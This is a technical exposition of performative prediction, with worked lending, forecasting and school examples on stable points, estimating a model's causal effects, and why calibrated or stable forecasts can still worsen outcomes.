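This is consistent with the distance bound, because L is large in this example. The loss changes with z at the rate |θ|, so L equals the largest permitted |θ|. With θ between −1 and 1, the bound places the optimum within 1.5 of the stable point, but every available model is within 1 of it, so the bound rules none of them out. Widening the range does not help, because the bound grows in proportion. With θ between −10 and 10, L is 10 and the bound is 15. Before assuming that the stable point is close to the optimum, an analyst would have to check that 2Lε/γ is small compared with the range of models under consideration.

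In the general form of the construction, the stable point is the worst model whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β), but retraining converges as long as ε is below γ/β. Between these two values, retraining reliably leads to the maximum of the performative risk. Miller and colleagues show that, beyond this construction, the performative risk is convex when ε is below γ/(2β) and the map satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. This condition requires that, for any fixed model, the data produced by deploying a weighted average of two models give no higher a loss than a mixture of the two models' data with the same weights. Convexity makes the optimum much easier to find by trying out models. For some maps, the risk is convex however strong the response is, as with an election forecast that shifts the final margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters.

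The construction proves that convergence alone guarantees nothing about the quality of the result, but it does not show how often retraining ends badly in real systems. Its loss rewards large forecasts that cause large outcomes, which is unusual for a forecasting loss. However, Perdomo's later work showed that even calibrated predictors can maximise the performative risk.

### The starting model

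Once the response is too strong for the convergence theorem, there may be several stable points, and the first model can decide which one retraining reaches. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give an example with a yes-or-no event whose probability p(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the forecast x rises from 0 to 1:

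p(x) = exp(1 − 1/(x(2 − x))) for x between 0 and 1, with p(0) = 0.

Under squared loss, retraining replaces the forecast x with p(x). Forecasts of 0 and 1 are stable. A third stable point lies near 0.23, but retraining moves forecasts on either side away from it. At its steepest, p rises by about two percentage points for each point added to the forecast, so ρ is about 2.

Suppose the event is the failure of Merton's bank, and x is a published forecast of that failure, which the forecaster revises after observing what happens at many similar banks. If the first forecast is 20%, the next ones are 17%, 11% and 2%, and soon no bank fails. If the first forecast is 25%, the next ones are 28%, 33%, 45% and 65%, and eventually every bank fails. In both cases, the forecaster ends with a loss of zero and has no reason to change the forecast.

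Dong and colleagues also derive conditions under which all starting models in a given region end up near the same local optimum. These conditions concern the shape of the performative risk, which an owner can't observe without deploying other models. The first model is usually trained on the pre-deployment record, so if there are several stable points, errors in that record can affect the long-run outcome as well as early forecasts. The owner will not be able to tell from later data that this has happened.

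### Stability whatever the response

Two papers from 2026 remove the conditions on the distribution map by requiring a mixture of models to be stable, rather than a single model. In a mixture, the owner picks a model at random from a list each time. As with the sequences of models described earlier, a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

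*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* connects this to regret. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. Regret is sublinear if its average per round tends to zero. Standard methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts the model by a small step after each observation, achieve sublinear regret for convex losses even if an adversary chooses the data after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also holds when the data come from people reacting to the model, since an adversary could have chosen the same data. After T rounds, a uniform mixture of the T deployed models is stable up to an error equal to the average regret, however strongly people respond and even if their response is discontinuous.

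The result covers squared loss and log loss. Without an added penalty on large parameters, these losses generally lack the strong convexity that the older theorem needs. The result also holds when several firms' models affect the same population, if each firm uses an algorithm with sublinear regret.

The paper returns to the example with the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0. If the forecaster fits each new forecast to all past outcomes instead of only the latest, the forecasts run 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and settle around ½, which is the optimum. But the outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, so nearly every forecast is wrong by about ½. The forecasts are stable only because no fixed forecast would have done better on such outcomes. The paper suggests that its theorem explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. The theorem does explain why the owner has no reason to switch to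 another fixed model, but it does not imply that the outcomes have become stable.

This route may take many deployments. With gradient descent and a convex loss, the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Farina and Perdomo observe that a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method deploys a model from the middle of the region still under consideration, uses the resulting data to find the direction in which the loss would rise, and discards the part of the region on that side. After repeating this enough times, it computes how often to use each deployed model, with no further deployments.

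For a model with d parameters and a permitted error α, this takes roughly d·log(1/α) deployments. Each tenfold reduction in error adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total by a hundred. When α is small, provably no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model, so randomisation is unnecessary.

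"Few" deployments means few relative to the accuracy achieved. Even ignoring constant factors, a model with a thousand parameters would need about a thousand deployments, which would take decades at a few dozen a year. The loss must also be convex in the parameters, which it generally isn't for neural networks. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity, every mixture misses stability by at least ¼ in some problems. These results therefore apply most directly to small, simple models such as traditional credit scores.

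### Loss and welfare

These theorems all concern predictive loss. Miller and colleagues describe the performative risk as the decision-maker's loss, and none of the assumptions or conclusions involve w, the welfare function of the people predicted. In the bank example, swapping the labels "fails" and "survives" would leave every theorem unchanged but turn the harmless stable point into the ruinous one.

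One might hope to repair this by including welfare in the loss. Suppose that a lender replaces ℓ(z; φ) with

ℓ(z; φ) − λw(z),

where λ is the weight that it gives to its borrowers' welfare. When the lender refits its model, it compares candidates φ on loans that already exist. The average of w(z) over those loans is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the comparison, and retraining returns exactly the same models as before, however large λ is. The welfare term cancels out of regret for the same reason. It does change the performative optimum, but to find that, the lender must know what would happen to borrowers under models other than the one in use.

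## Estimating a model's effects from data collected while it is in use

To choose a model that is good for borrowers, a lender has to know how they would fare under models it is not using. It can study its records of past applicants' features, scores and repayment without putting anyone at risk. But, as the coin example showed, if the records all come from a single model, the lender may not be able to tell whether the scores cause defaults, no matter how many records it has. Researchers have found several conditions under which they can estimate a model's effect from such data. Each relies on variation in the predictions, or in what people do with them, that an analyst can separate from differences between the applicants.

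### The effect of a prediction

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the problem with three variables. A person's features X determine the prediction Ŷ through the deployed model f, and the outcome Y depends on both:

Ŷ = f(X)

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise, where the noise averages zero.

In lending, a low income makes default more likely directly, because the borrower has less money, and also indirectly, through the forecast and the interest rate. The quantity to estimate is

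M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" is standard notation for an intervention. It distinguishes the effect of giving applicants a high score from the fact that applicants with high scores default more often.

M is useful because it stays the same whichever model the bank deploys. To evaluate a new model before deploying it, the bank would calculate the model's prediction for each past applicant and use M to find the expected outcome.

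The ordinary relationship between features and outcomes does change with the model. Suppose that Y = g₁(X) + αŶ + noise, where α is the strength of the performative effect. An analyst who ignores the predictions and fits outcomes to features gets g₁(x) + αf(x), which depends on the old model f. Under a new model, the analyst's squared loss rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 20 percentage points, the analyst's forecasts will be off by 10 points. The loss does not rise if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, as it does once retraining has reached a stable point.

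Recording the predictions is necessary for estimating M but usually isn't enough. Most models are deterministic, so applicants with the same features always get the same prediction. The records then contain applicants with features x and prediction f(x), but none with features x and any other prediction. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. The true M fits these records, but so does the function M(x, f(x)), which depends only on the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions M is not identifiable from data collected under a deterministic model, much as a regression can't separate the effects of two perfectly correlated variables.

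### Two explanations for a 60% default rate

A simple example shows what the bank can and cannot learn. (All its numbers are invented.) Take a group of applicants with identical features, and let f be the bank's forecast of their default rate. The actual rate is

g + αf, with g = 0.30 and α = 0.5.

Here g is a single number, the default rate when the forecast is zero. The bank fits its first model to loans it made when it treated every borrower as risk-free, so its first forecast is 30%, and it then retrains the model.

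| Deployment | Forecast | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 56.25% |
| 4 | 56.25% | 58.1% |
| Stable point | 60% | 60% |

At the stable point the bank forecasts a default rate of 60% and observes 60%. These data fit every combination of α and g with g = 0.60 × (1 − α), so they can't show how many of the defaults result from the forecast. It could be half of them (α = 0.5, g = 0.30) or none (α = 0, g = 0.60).

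A bank that has kept the data from its first two deployments can do better. When the forecast rose from 30% to 45%, the default rate rose from 45% to 52.5%, so

α = 0.075 / 0.15 = 0.5,

and g = 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. This calculation assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime. If α were zero and a worsening economy had raised the default rate from 45% to 52.5%, the bank would have seen the same figures.

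Such comparisons also become less informative with every round, because retraining makes successive forecasts more alike. With 10,000 loans per deployment, comparing the first two deployments gives an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.05. The forecasts in the fifth and sixth deployments differ by less than one percentage point, which raises the standard error to about 0.74, too large to distinguish a strong effect from none. Data from the early, inaccurate models are therefore the most useful for estimating α, though a bank has little other reason to keep them.

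A correct estimate of g gives the default rate under a forecast of zero. This equals the default rate without the model only if the bank would then treat applicants as free of risk. Suppose instead that, without the model, loan officers would set interest rates as though the risk were 20%. The default rate would then be 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 40%. Compared with that rate, the stable model causes 20 extra defaults per hundred applicants, whereas a comparison with g gives 30. To calculate the model's effect, the bank needs to know how the officers would set rates without it, and its records of the model's forecasts don't contain that information.

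### Three ways to identify the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions under which data from a single deployment are enough.

The most dependable way to estimate a model's effects while it is in use is to randomize its predictions. Suppose the bank at the stable point tosses a coin for each applicant and uses a forecast of 55% or 65% instead of 60%. If α = 0.5, then 57.5% of those with the lower forecast default and 62.5% of those with the higher one. If α = 0, both rates are 60%. The two groups contain the same kind of people and face the same economy, so only the forecasts or chance can explain a difference between their default rates. With 10,000 loans, the standard error of α is about 0.1.

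However, randomisation identifies the effect only for predictions that people had some chance of receiving. Formally, for any features x, the new model's predictions must lie within the range that the old, randomised model could have produced. In the example, the bank learns the default rate at forecasts of 55% and 65%. To conclude that the rate would be 30% at a forecast of zero, it has to assume that the response is linear over a distance more than five times the interval it tested.

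A system's output may already be partly random for other reasons. Differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, often adds random noise to it, and online platforms routinely randomise what they show to users. In lending, though, random forecasts would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently rules this out.

Another way is to use a deployed model that is more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes. In their example the feature x is a single number, the true relationship is linear, and the model's prediction contains a term in x². With convenient numbers, let

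Y = 0.2x + 0.5Ŷ + noise and Ŷ = 0.4x + 0.2x².

Substituting the prediction gives an average outcome of 0.4x + 0.1x². An analyst who knows that the features act linearly can conclude that the curved part, 0.1x², came from the prediction. The prediction's curved part is 0.2x², so its effect is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The direct effect of x is the rest of the linear part, 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the model were Ŷ = 0.4x, the average outcome would be 0.4x, and the analyst could not distinguish a direct effect of 0.4 and no prediction effect from a direct effect of 0.2 and a prediction effect of 0.5.

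This depends on knowing that the direct relationship is linear. The data would be identical if predictions had no effect and the features themselves produced the term 0.1x², so an analyst can't check the assumption against the records. And most people who use complex models do so because they suspect the true relationship is not simple.

The condition fails if the bank retrains until each forecast equals the default rate it produces. At that stable point, f(x) = g₁(x) + αf(x), so f(x) = g₁(x)/(1 − α). The model is then a multiple of the true direct relationship and no more complex than it. In the numerical example, retraining on enough data would remove the x² term. The method therefore works best before the model reaches a stable point.

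The remaining condition is that predictions take only a few values, as when a bank sorts applicants into "high risk" and "low risk". Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but get different labels. If the default rate otherwise changes smoothly with the features but jumps from 40% to 50% at the cut-off, the label accounts for the ten-point increase. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study risk scores in schools. Unlike excess complexity, the jump remains after retraining as long as the bank keeps sorting applicants into classes.

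The jump measures the effect on people near the cut-off. To apply it to everyone, the analyst must assume that the effects are separable, Y = g₁(X) + g₂(Ŷ) + noise, so that a "high risk" label adds the same number of points for all applicants. This is doubtful in lending, where a higher interest rate may ruin someone who can barely afford the loan but hardly matter to someone with savings. This method would be fairly safe for evaluating a new model that moved the cut-off slightly, but not one that gave the label to quite different people.

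### A test with census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census data with a simulated performative effect. They took people's real features, such as age, occupation and education, and generated an outcome as a linear function of the features, plus α times a model's prediction, plus random noise. They then trained a second model, called a meta-model, to predict the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction. They tested the meta-model on data produced under a very different predictor, trained on randomly shuffled outcomes. They used 200,000 samples and repeated each experiment ten times.

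When the deployed model was deterministic and linear, including its prediction as a feature made the error worse. The prediction was almost identical to the direct effect of the features, so the meta-model attributed the whole outcome to it and learned Y = (1 + α)Ŷ. This fitted the training data but failed when another model supplied the predictions. According to the experiment's equations, the meta-model's error then equals the difference between the old and new predictions, however weak the performative effect is. A model that ignores predictions has an error α times as large, so with α = 0.1, including the prediction makes the error ten times larger.

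The researchers then changed the deployed model to meet each condition in turn, by adding random noise to its predictions, giving it squared features, or rounding its output. In all three cases the meta-model did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment. Even a small amount of noise was enough, and so was a moderate amount of data.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary supervised learning can recover the effect from a realistic number of cases when the conditions hold. Because the researchers wrote the equation that generated the outcomes, it doesn't show that the conditions hold in any real setting. The failure is the more useful warning in practice, because an analyst who adds past scores to a regression gets a precise-looking coefficient whether or not the data identify it, and the regression fits the existing data equally well either way.

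### Recording what people would have done

In many applications a prediction affects the outcome only through a human decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*, use this to estimate the no-model world directly. They treat deployment as a switch D between two "domains": D = 1 when decision-makers see the predictions and D = 0 when they don't. The deployment effect is

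τ = E[Y | do(D = 1)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)],

which is the model's effect relative to the no-model world. They also define a retraining effect, which compares the old model with its replacement. They prove that outcomes and features from one domain do not identify the average outcome in the other, so a further kind of data is necessary.

They call the extra data a domain pivot. It consists of variables that, together with the features, account for everything the model does to the outcome. If a bank's score matters only because it changes the interest rate, and nothing the bank has left out affects both the rate and the risk of default, then the features and the interest rate are a domain pivot. The bank can then proceed as follows:

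1. From loans made with the model in use, it estimates how often applicants with given features default at each interest rate.
2. For new applicants, a loan officer writes down the rate that he or she would charge before seeing the score. The officer then looks at the score and makes the actual decision.
3. The bank averages the default rates from step 1 over the intended interest rates from step 2.

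Suppose that 70% of a certain group default if charged a high interest rate and 20% if charged a low one. With the score, officers charge 80% of the group the high rate, so 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% default. Without it, they would charge only 20% of the group the high rate, and an estimated 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% would default. The bank can therefore estimate, without switching the model off, that the model causes 30 extra defaults per hundred applicants in this group.

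The same method can evaluate a model before deployment. In a hospital, one doctor sees the prediction and records a treatment, while another doctor who has not seen it chooses the treatment the patient receives.

Boeken and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data about a warning system. Without the system, about half of the cases have a bad outcome. When the system predicts a risk above one half, someone takes an action that prevents the outcome. Before deployment, they estimated from intended actions alone that the system would lower the rate of bad outcomes by 0.47. (The risk formula printed in the paper would give a fall of only about 0.28, so the simulation presumably used a steeper curve.) They then retrained the system on data from its own deployment. The first version had prevented bad outcomes in the high-risk cases, so those cases looked safe in the new data, and the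 retrained version no longer raised the alarm for them. Using the method, they estimated that deploying the retrained version would raise the rate by 0.47, cancelling the whole benefit.

They argue that such a system should predict what the risk would be without it, even though the outcomes will then differ from the predictions. They show that this prediction is optimal when the action lowers the risk to a known level and people want to take that action sparingly. The domain pivot makes it possible to estimate this risk while the system is running.

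The method's weakest assumption is that the pivot is complete. An officer may charge a higher rate because an applicant seemed evasive in the interview. If evasive applicants also default more often, step 1 overstates the effect of the interest rate, unless the bank has recorded the officer's impression. Nobody can test this assumption before deployment, because there are no outcomes from the other domain to compare. Each decision must also occur often enough while the model is in use. If every applicant in the group now pays the high rate, the bank has no data on defaults at the low one.

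An intended decision also differs from a real one. Officers may be careless when nothing depends on their answer, and years of working with the score may have shaped their own judgement. In that case, their answers show how they would decide if the bank switched its model off today, rather than how they would decide had they never seen it. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements can be restrictive, and that their method is unnecessary where a randomised trial of the deployment is possible and ethical. But post-deployment checks of any kind seem to be rare. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of the medical AI devices that the US regulator approved between 2015 and 2020, which found that hardly any had been evaluated after deployment.

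Lenders also cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted. Boeken and colleagues extend their result to these missing outcomes, provided the pivot also accounts for who was accepted.

### Effects of outside events on a platform

An outside investigator cannot randomise a platform's recommendations or query its algorithm to find out what it would have recommended in other circumstances. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask whether such an investigator can still estimate what they call the steerability of consumption, meaning the change in what people consume when the platform switches from one action to another. This is difficult because what people watched before affects both what the platform recommends and what they watch next.

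They describe consumption x and platform actions u as a system that evolves over time:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + shockₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

People's viewing this week depends on their viewing last week, last week's recommendations and outside events. Recommendations depend on current viewing and earlier recommendations. The functions h and r can be deterministic.

Suppose two users both watch 5 hours of cooking videos this week. Last week the first user was on holiday and got only 2 recommendations for cooking videos, while the second got 8. The platform sets each week's number of recommendations to the hours watched plus half of last week's number, so the first user now gets 6 and the second gets 9. If people like the first user watch 4.9 hours next week and people like the second watch 6.1, then the 3 extra recommendations have added 1.2 hours, or 0.4 hours each. The comparison is fair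 because both users watched the same amount this week, and their recommendations differ only because last week's did.

This requires two separate shocks. One, such as the holiday, makes past recommendations differ. The other must vary this week's viewing independently, so that users with different histories can end up watching the same five hours. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive periods are enough for identification if the platform responds to them sufficiently, and that one shock is generally not enough if the investigator sees only the latest period. One shock can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the investigator has longer records. The platform must also have some memory. If it set recommendations by current viewing alone, both users would get the same recommendations, and the investigator would have no difference to compare.

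The calculation depends on the assumption that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the second user has a long-standing love of cooking that this week's hours do not reflect, the calculation will count the habit's effects as effects of the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues reply that an investigator can include long-term habits in the description of the current state, for instance as the share of past clicks in each category. This helps only with habits the investigator has thought to measure.

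One could avoid the assumption by comparing only users with the same long history, but such users soon become hard to find. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating the price as the "platform action" and the quantity sold as the consumption. They classed each price and each quantity as high or low. When they matched periods on only the latest quantity, every history had been followed by both high and low prices. When they matched on the last five quantities, 5 of the 31 histories had never been followed by a high price. When they matched on the last nine, 73 of the 145 histories had never been followed by one, and these 73 made up about a quarter of the data.

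They conclude that the short history works well in practice, but their evidence is limited. Their test of bias compares estimates from resampled data with an estimate from the original data that uses the same length of history. This can reveal instability, but it can't show whether demand several periods back also matters. They also had no experiment with avocado prices that could show the correct answer. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue more modestly that a slightly false assumption can be worthwhile if the error it introduces is smaller than the gain in precision.

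### Changing people and learning about them

Variation in a model's predictions helps its owner estimate their effect on people. The owner usually also wants to learn about the people themselves, and a strong effect makes this harder. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model trained on a sample of people who react to its predictions will work for the wider population. Their upper bounds on the error grow with the share of the sample that reacts. Under strong reactions, the bounds can also grow exponentially with the number of times the owner retrains on the same people. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite, so the model appears accurate in the data until the owner deploys it more widely.

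They illustrate the bounds with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). If a job centre's predictions had caused these changes, the bound would guarantee with 95% confidence that the model's loss in the population exceeds its training loss by no more than about 0.3. That is a large margin, because the loss is log loss, and a forecast of one half for everyone scores 0.69. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the margin and the reactions to the predictions for the other 0.29. In a simulation where the job centre gave training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, the guarantee weakened as more people received it.

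The evidence shows a weakening only in a worst-case guarantee that makes few assumptions about how people react. This is somewhat narrower than the fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it that Rodemann and colleagues describe. A model's actual error may be much smaller than that guarantee allows, and someone who knows more about the reactions, for example from randomised predictions, can obtain better guarantees.

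They advise using data from before and after deployment for different purposes. Of the successive models, the one the owner fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee for new people. The later samples are still useful for estimating how many people will react. In the lending example, the bank would likewise keep its pre-deployment record to learn about its applicants and use the early deployments to learn how it influences them.

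If the owner already knows the performative effect, pre-deployment data can be enough. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider models that sort people into two classes, where each label changes the probability of the outcome by a known linear formula. For example, labelling an applicant as a future defaulter might raise the probability of default from p to p + 0.2(1 − p), while the other label leaves it unchanged. They show how to use pre-deployment data alone to calculate an unbiased estimate of any model's error after deployment. Minimising this estimate comes as close as desired to the performative optimum, given enough data and a class of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

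*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea for cases where people change their features. The model's owner must know how deployment moves each data point, but does not need to know the distribution of the data.

The owner needs to know the four parameters in Kirev and colleagues' formula fairly exactly. If the owner knows each one only to within an interval, and the lengths of the four intervals add up to 0.2, then for any algorithm there are cases in which, with probability at least one half, its error rate is at least 5 percentage points above the optimum. More old data cannot reduce this excess error, because the old data contain no information about the effect.

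An owner who knows the model's effect can also exploit it. If a bank labels as safe a group of applicants whose default rate was 45% before deployment, it is wrong about 45% of them. If it labels them as future defaulters, 56% will default and it is wrong about 44%. A bank that minimises its errors therefore chooses the second label, causing 11 additional defaults per hundred applicants to make one fewer mistake. In Kirev and colleagues' simulations with strong effects, accuracy rose to as much as 100% because the models learned to predict labels that their own predictions made certain.

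### Spillovers, changing features and missing records

Most of these methods assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. Suppose that the default rate in a town is

0.30 + 0.3 × (own forecast) + 0.2 × (average forecast in the town),

perhaps because people who pay high interest spend less in local shops. If everyone has a forecast of 60%, then 60% default, as before. A bank that randomises forecasts within the town leaves the average unchanged and finds an effect of 0.3. It would calculate a default rate of 42% under a forecast of zero for everyone, when the correct figure is 30%. The comparison of two early deployments would give the full effect of 0.5, because it changes everyone's forecast at once, but a recession could distort it. Randomising whole towns would avoid both errors, at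 the cost of having far fewer units to compare.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions do not change people's features. If applicants change their habits to score better, the bank's estimate of a new model's performance relies on last year's applicants, who no longer resemble this year's. People who closed accounts only to look safer may also repay less reliably than people who were careful all along, and because both groups now have the same features, the function M may change as well.

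Finally, estimating a model's effects requires a record of its predictions. A bank can recompute a deterministic model's scores if it has saved the model and the applicants' features as they were at the time, but it can't reconstruct random noise that it didn't record. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that public benchmark data sets seldom include predictions. Rodemann and colleagues had more than 60 million rows of German employment data from 1975 to 2017, but could use them only to illustrate their bounds, because a real application would have required historical records of predictions.

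## Why accuracy at a stable point says little about the objective

A well-fitted stable model makes accurate forecasts whether those forecasts help borrowers, harm them or make no difference. A bank whose records contain no useful variation in its forecasts can still check that 60% of the applicants given a 60% chance of default do default. People often mean only this when they say a model works, so the owner of an accurate model may see little reason to estimate its effects.

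### The case for stability

The owner of a stable model has good reason to be content with it. Its forecasts match the outcomes that follow when people act on them, which fitting a model to old loans does not ensure. Refitting returns the same model, so the owner has no reason to retrain. The owner can confirm both properties from current data, without experimenting on customers or knowing how they respond. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required only that a public forecast match the outcome after people react to it.

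For the forecasts they studied, this was enough to remove all error, because a candidate's share of the vote is a single number that a forecast can match exactly. But a bank that correctly forecasts a 60% default rate still doesn't know which applicants will default, so it still has a loss. The size of that loss depends on the default rate, which the bank's forecast has helped to cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point, that stable and optimal models can differ because machine learning does not assume that perfect prediction is possible.

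Their reply to the case for stability is that data from a stable point do not refute the model's optimality, but do not establish it either. Their split of performative risk into learning and steering makes this precise. Suppose the bank uses model φ and considers replacing it with θ. Adding and subtracting the new model's loss on current data, Risk(θ, D(φ)), gives

PR(θ) − PR(φ) = [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(φ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

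The left bracket measures learning, and the right one measures steering. If φ is stable, the learning bracket is by definition never negative, so any improvement on φ must come entirely from steering.

The bank's data determine only the learning bracket. Checking the stable model therefore confirms that the bank has nothing left to learn from current data, but doesn't show what it could achieve by steering. Both brackets also measure only loss, so neither shows whether a shift in the data would be good for borrowers.

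### Calibration without knowing how people respond

Perdomo proved that calibration is always achievable when forecasts influence outcomes but not features. Accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the objective than it would be if it were hard to achieve when the world reacts to forecasts.

Perdomo's proof can use any of several existing forecasting algorithms. One of them is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each forecast it could make next, K29 adds up its past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts, giving more weight to closer matches. It looks for a forecast at which this total is zero, so that past overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If the total has the same sign for every possible forecast, it forecasts 0% or 100%. Whatever happens next, the new error cannot reinforce an existing bias. The accumulated error therefore grows only with the square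 root of the number of forecasts, and the average error tends to zero.

The algorithm stays calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to make the forecaster look bad. People reacting to a forecast can't make calibration any harder than that opponent does. The algorithm never has to learn how they react, so its calibration isn't evidence that anyone understands how the forecasts affect outcomes.

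Perdomo also proved that sufficiently calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are stable. The proof compares the real outcomes with artificial ones, each drawn at random with the forecast as the probability of "yes".

1. If the forecasts are calibrated in the respects that matter for squared loss, their average loss is the same on the real outcomes as on the artificial ones.
2. The same holds for a rival model, as long as the errors of the forecasts show no pattern related to the rival's predictions.
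3. On the artificial outcomes, the forecasts are the true probabilities. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so no rival can have a lower loss there.
4. Hence no rival has a lower loss on the real outcomes, which makes the forecasts stable.

The same comparison explains why the data can look as if the model had no influence. The artificial outcomes come from an imaginary world in which the probabilities were fixed in advance and the forecaster only reported them.

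### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo's example of how bad such forecasts can be has no features, only a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the forecast p:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast is correct, because the probability always differs from it by one percentage point. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each time to choose between 50% and, say, 50.01%. The event's probability is 51% after a forecast of 50% and 49.01% after a forecast of 50.01%. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.005%.

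| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
| 50% or 50.01%, at random | 50.005% on average | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The forecaster can control the event almost completely, yet the calibrated forecasts leave it as uncertain as a coin toss. They explain none of the variance in the outcomes, and their loss is within 0.0001 of the worst that any single forecast can have. The retraining example from Miller and colleagues already showed that a stable model can maximise the performative risk. Perdomo's example shows that passing a very wide range of calibration tests does not prevent this.

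Perdomo's informal statement of the theorem covers all bounded tests, but the formal one covers only tests whose result changes continuously with the forecast. An analyst who compared cases forecast at exactly 50% with those at 50.01% would find that the event happened two percentage points less often in the second group. Since the forecaster assigned these forecasts at random, this amounts to a small randomised experiment, and with 10,000 cases the difference would be about twice its standard error. The analyst could conclude that the forecasts affect the event, but would probably get the direction wrong. The comparison suggests a self-negating forecast, although over the whole range higher forecasts make the event far more likely.

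This response function is artificial. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses a more familiar case, the early warning systems that US states use to identify pupils at risk of not graduating. If a school helps these pupils and the help works, the forecasts will look wrong.

Requiring calibration could reduce the number of pupils who graduate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of a group of pupils graduate without help and 90% with it, and that the school helps everyone whose forecast is below 50%. If the system forecasts 30% for all of them, they all get help and 90% graduate, so the forecast is off by 60 points. A calibrated system would have to stay close to 50%, forecasting slightly less for a random third of the pupils and slightly more for the others. Only that third would get help, and 50% of the whole group would graduate, which is 40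 fewer graduates per hundred pupils. The 30% forecast is better because it predicts what would happen without the system, as Boeken and colleagues recommend for decision support, but it would fail an ordinary accuracy audit.

### A more predictable world with more defaults

Performative optimality does not solve the problem, even though it takes into account the world each model would produce. In an invented example, a bank forecasts the default rate for a group of loan applicants with identical features. It charges them an ordinary interest rate if the forecast is below 60%, and a punitive rate otherwise. Of these applicants, 30% default at the ordinary rate and 95% at the punitive rate.

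Two forecasts are self-consistent. If the bank forecasts 30%, it charges the ordinary rate and 30% of borrowers default. If it forecasts 95%, it charges the punitive rate and 95% default. Both are calibrated and stable. A calibrated forecast of q has an expected squared loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast.

| | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 95% |
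|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 30% | 95% |
| Squared loss | 0.21 | 0.0475 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 70% | 95% |

The 95% forecast is more accurate by all of these measures, and it is also the performative optimum. A system rewarded only for accuracy, and able to choose between the two worlds, would choose the one with 65 more defaults per hundred applicants.

The loss falls as outcomes become more certain, whether those outcomes are good or bad for the people affected. If a very low interest rate reduced defaults to 5%, a forecast of 5% would also have a loss of 0.0475, so minimising the loss would not favour either extreme over the other.

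An ordinary comparison of models could take the bank from 30% to 95%, although routine retraining would not, because it stays at whichever stable point it has reached. Suppose that the bank's northern branches use the 30% forecast and its southern branches use the 95% forecast, perhaps because they started with different records. At the end of the year, head office could compare the two models' prediction losses and adopt the southern model everywhere, without anyone at the bank wanting more defaults.

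A real lender would notice that it was losing money on 95% of these loans. The example is more worrying when the scores come from a company that sells them and competes on their accuracy, because that company doesn't lose money when borrowers default. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that scores can create "the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". They were arguing that scoring can have this effect and did not measure how often it does.

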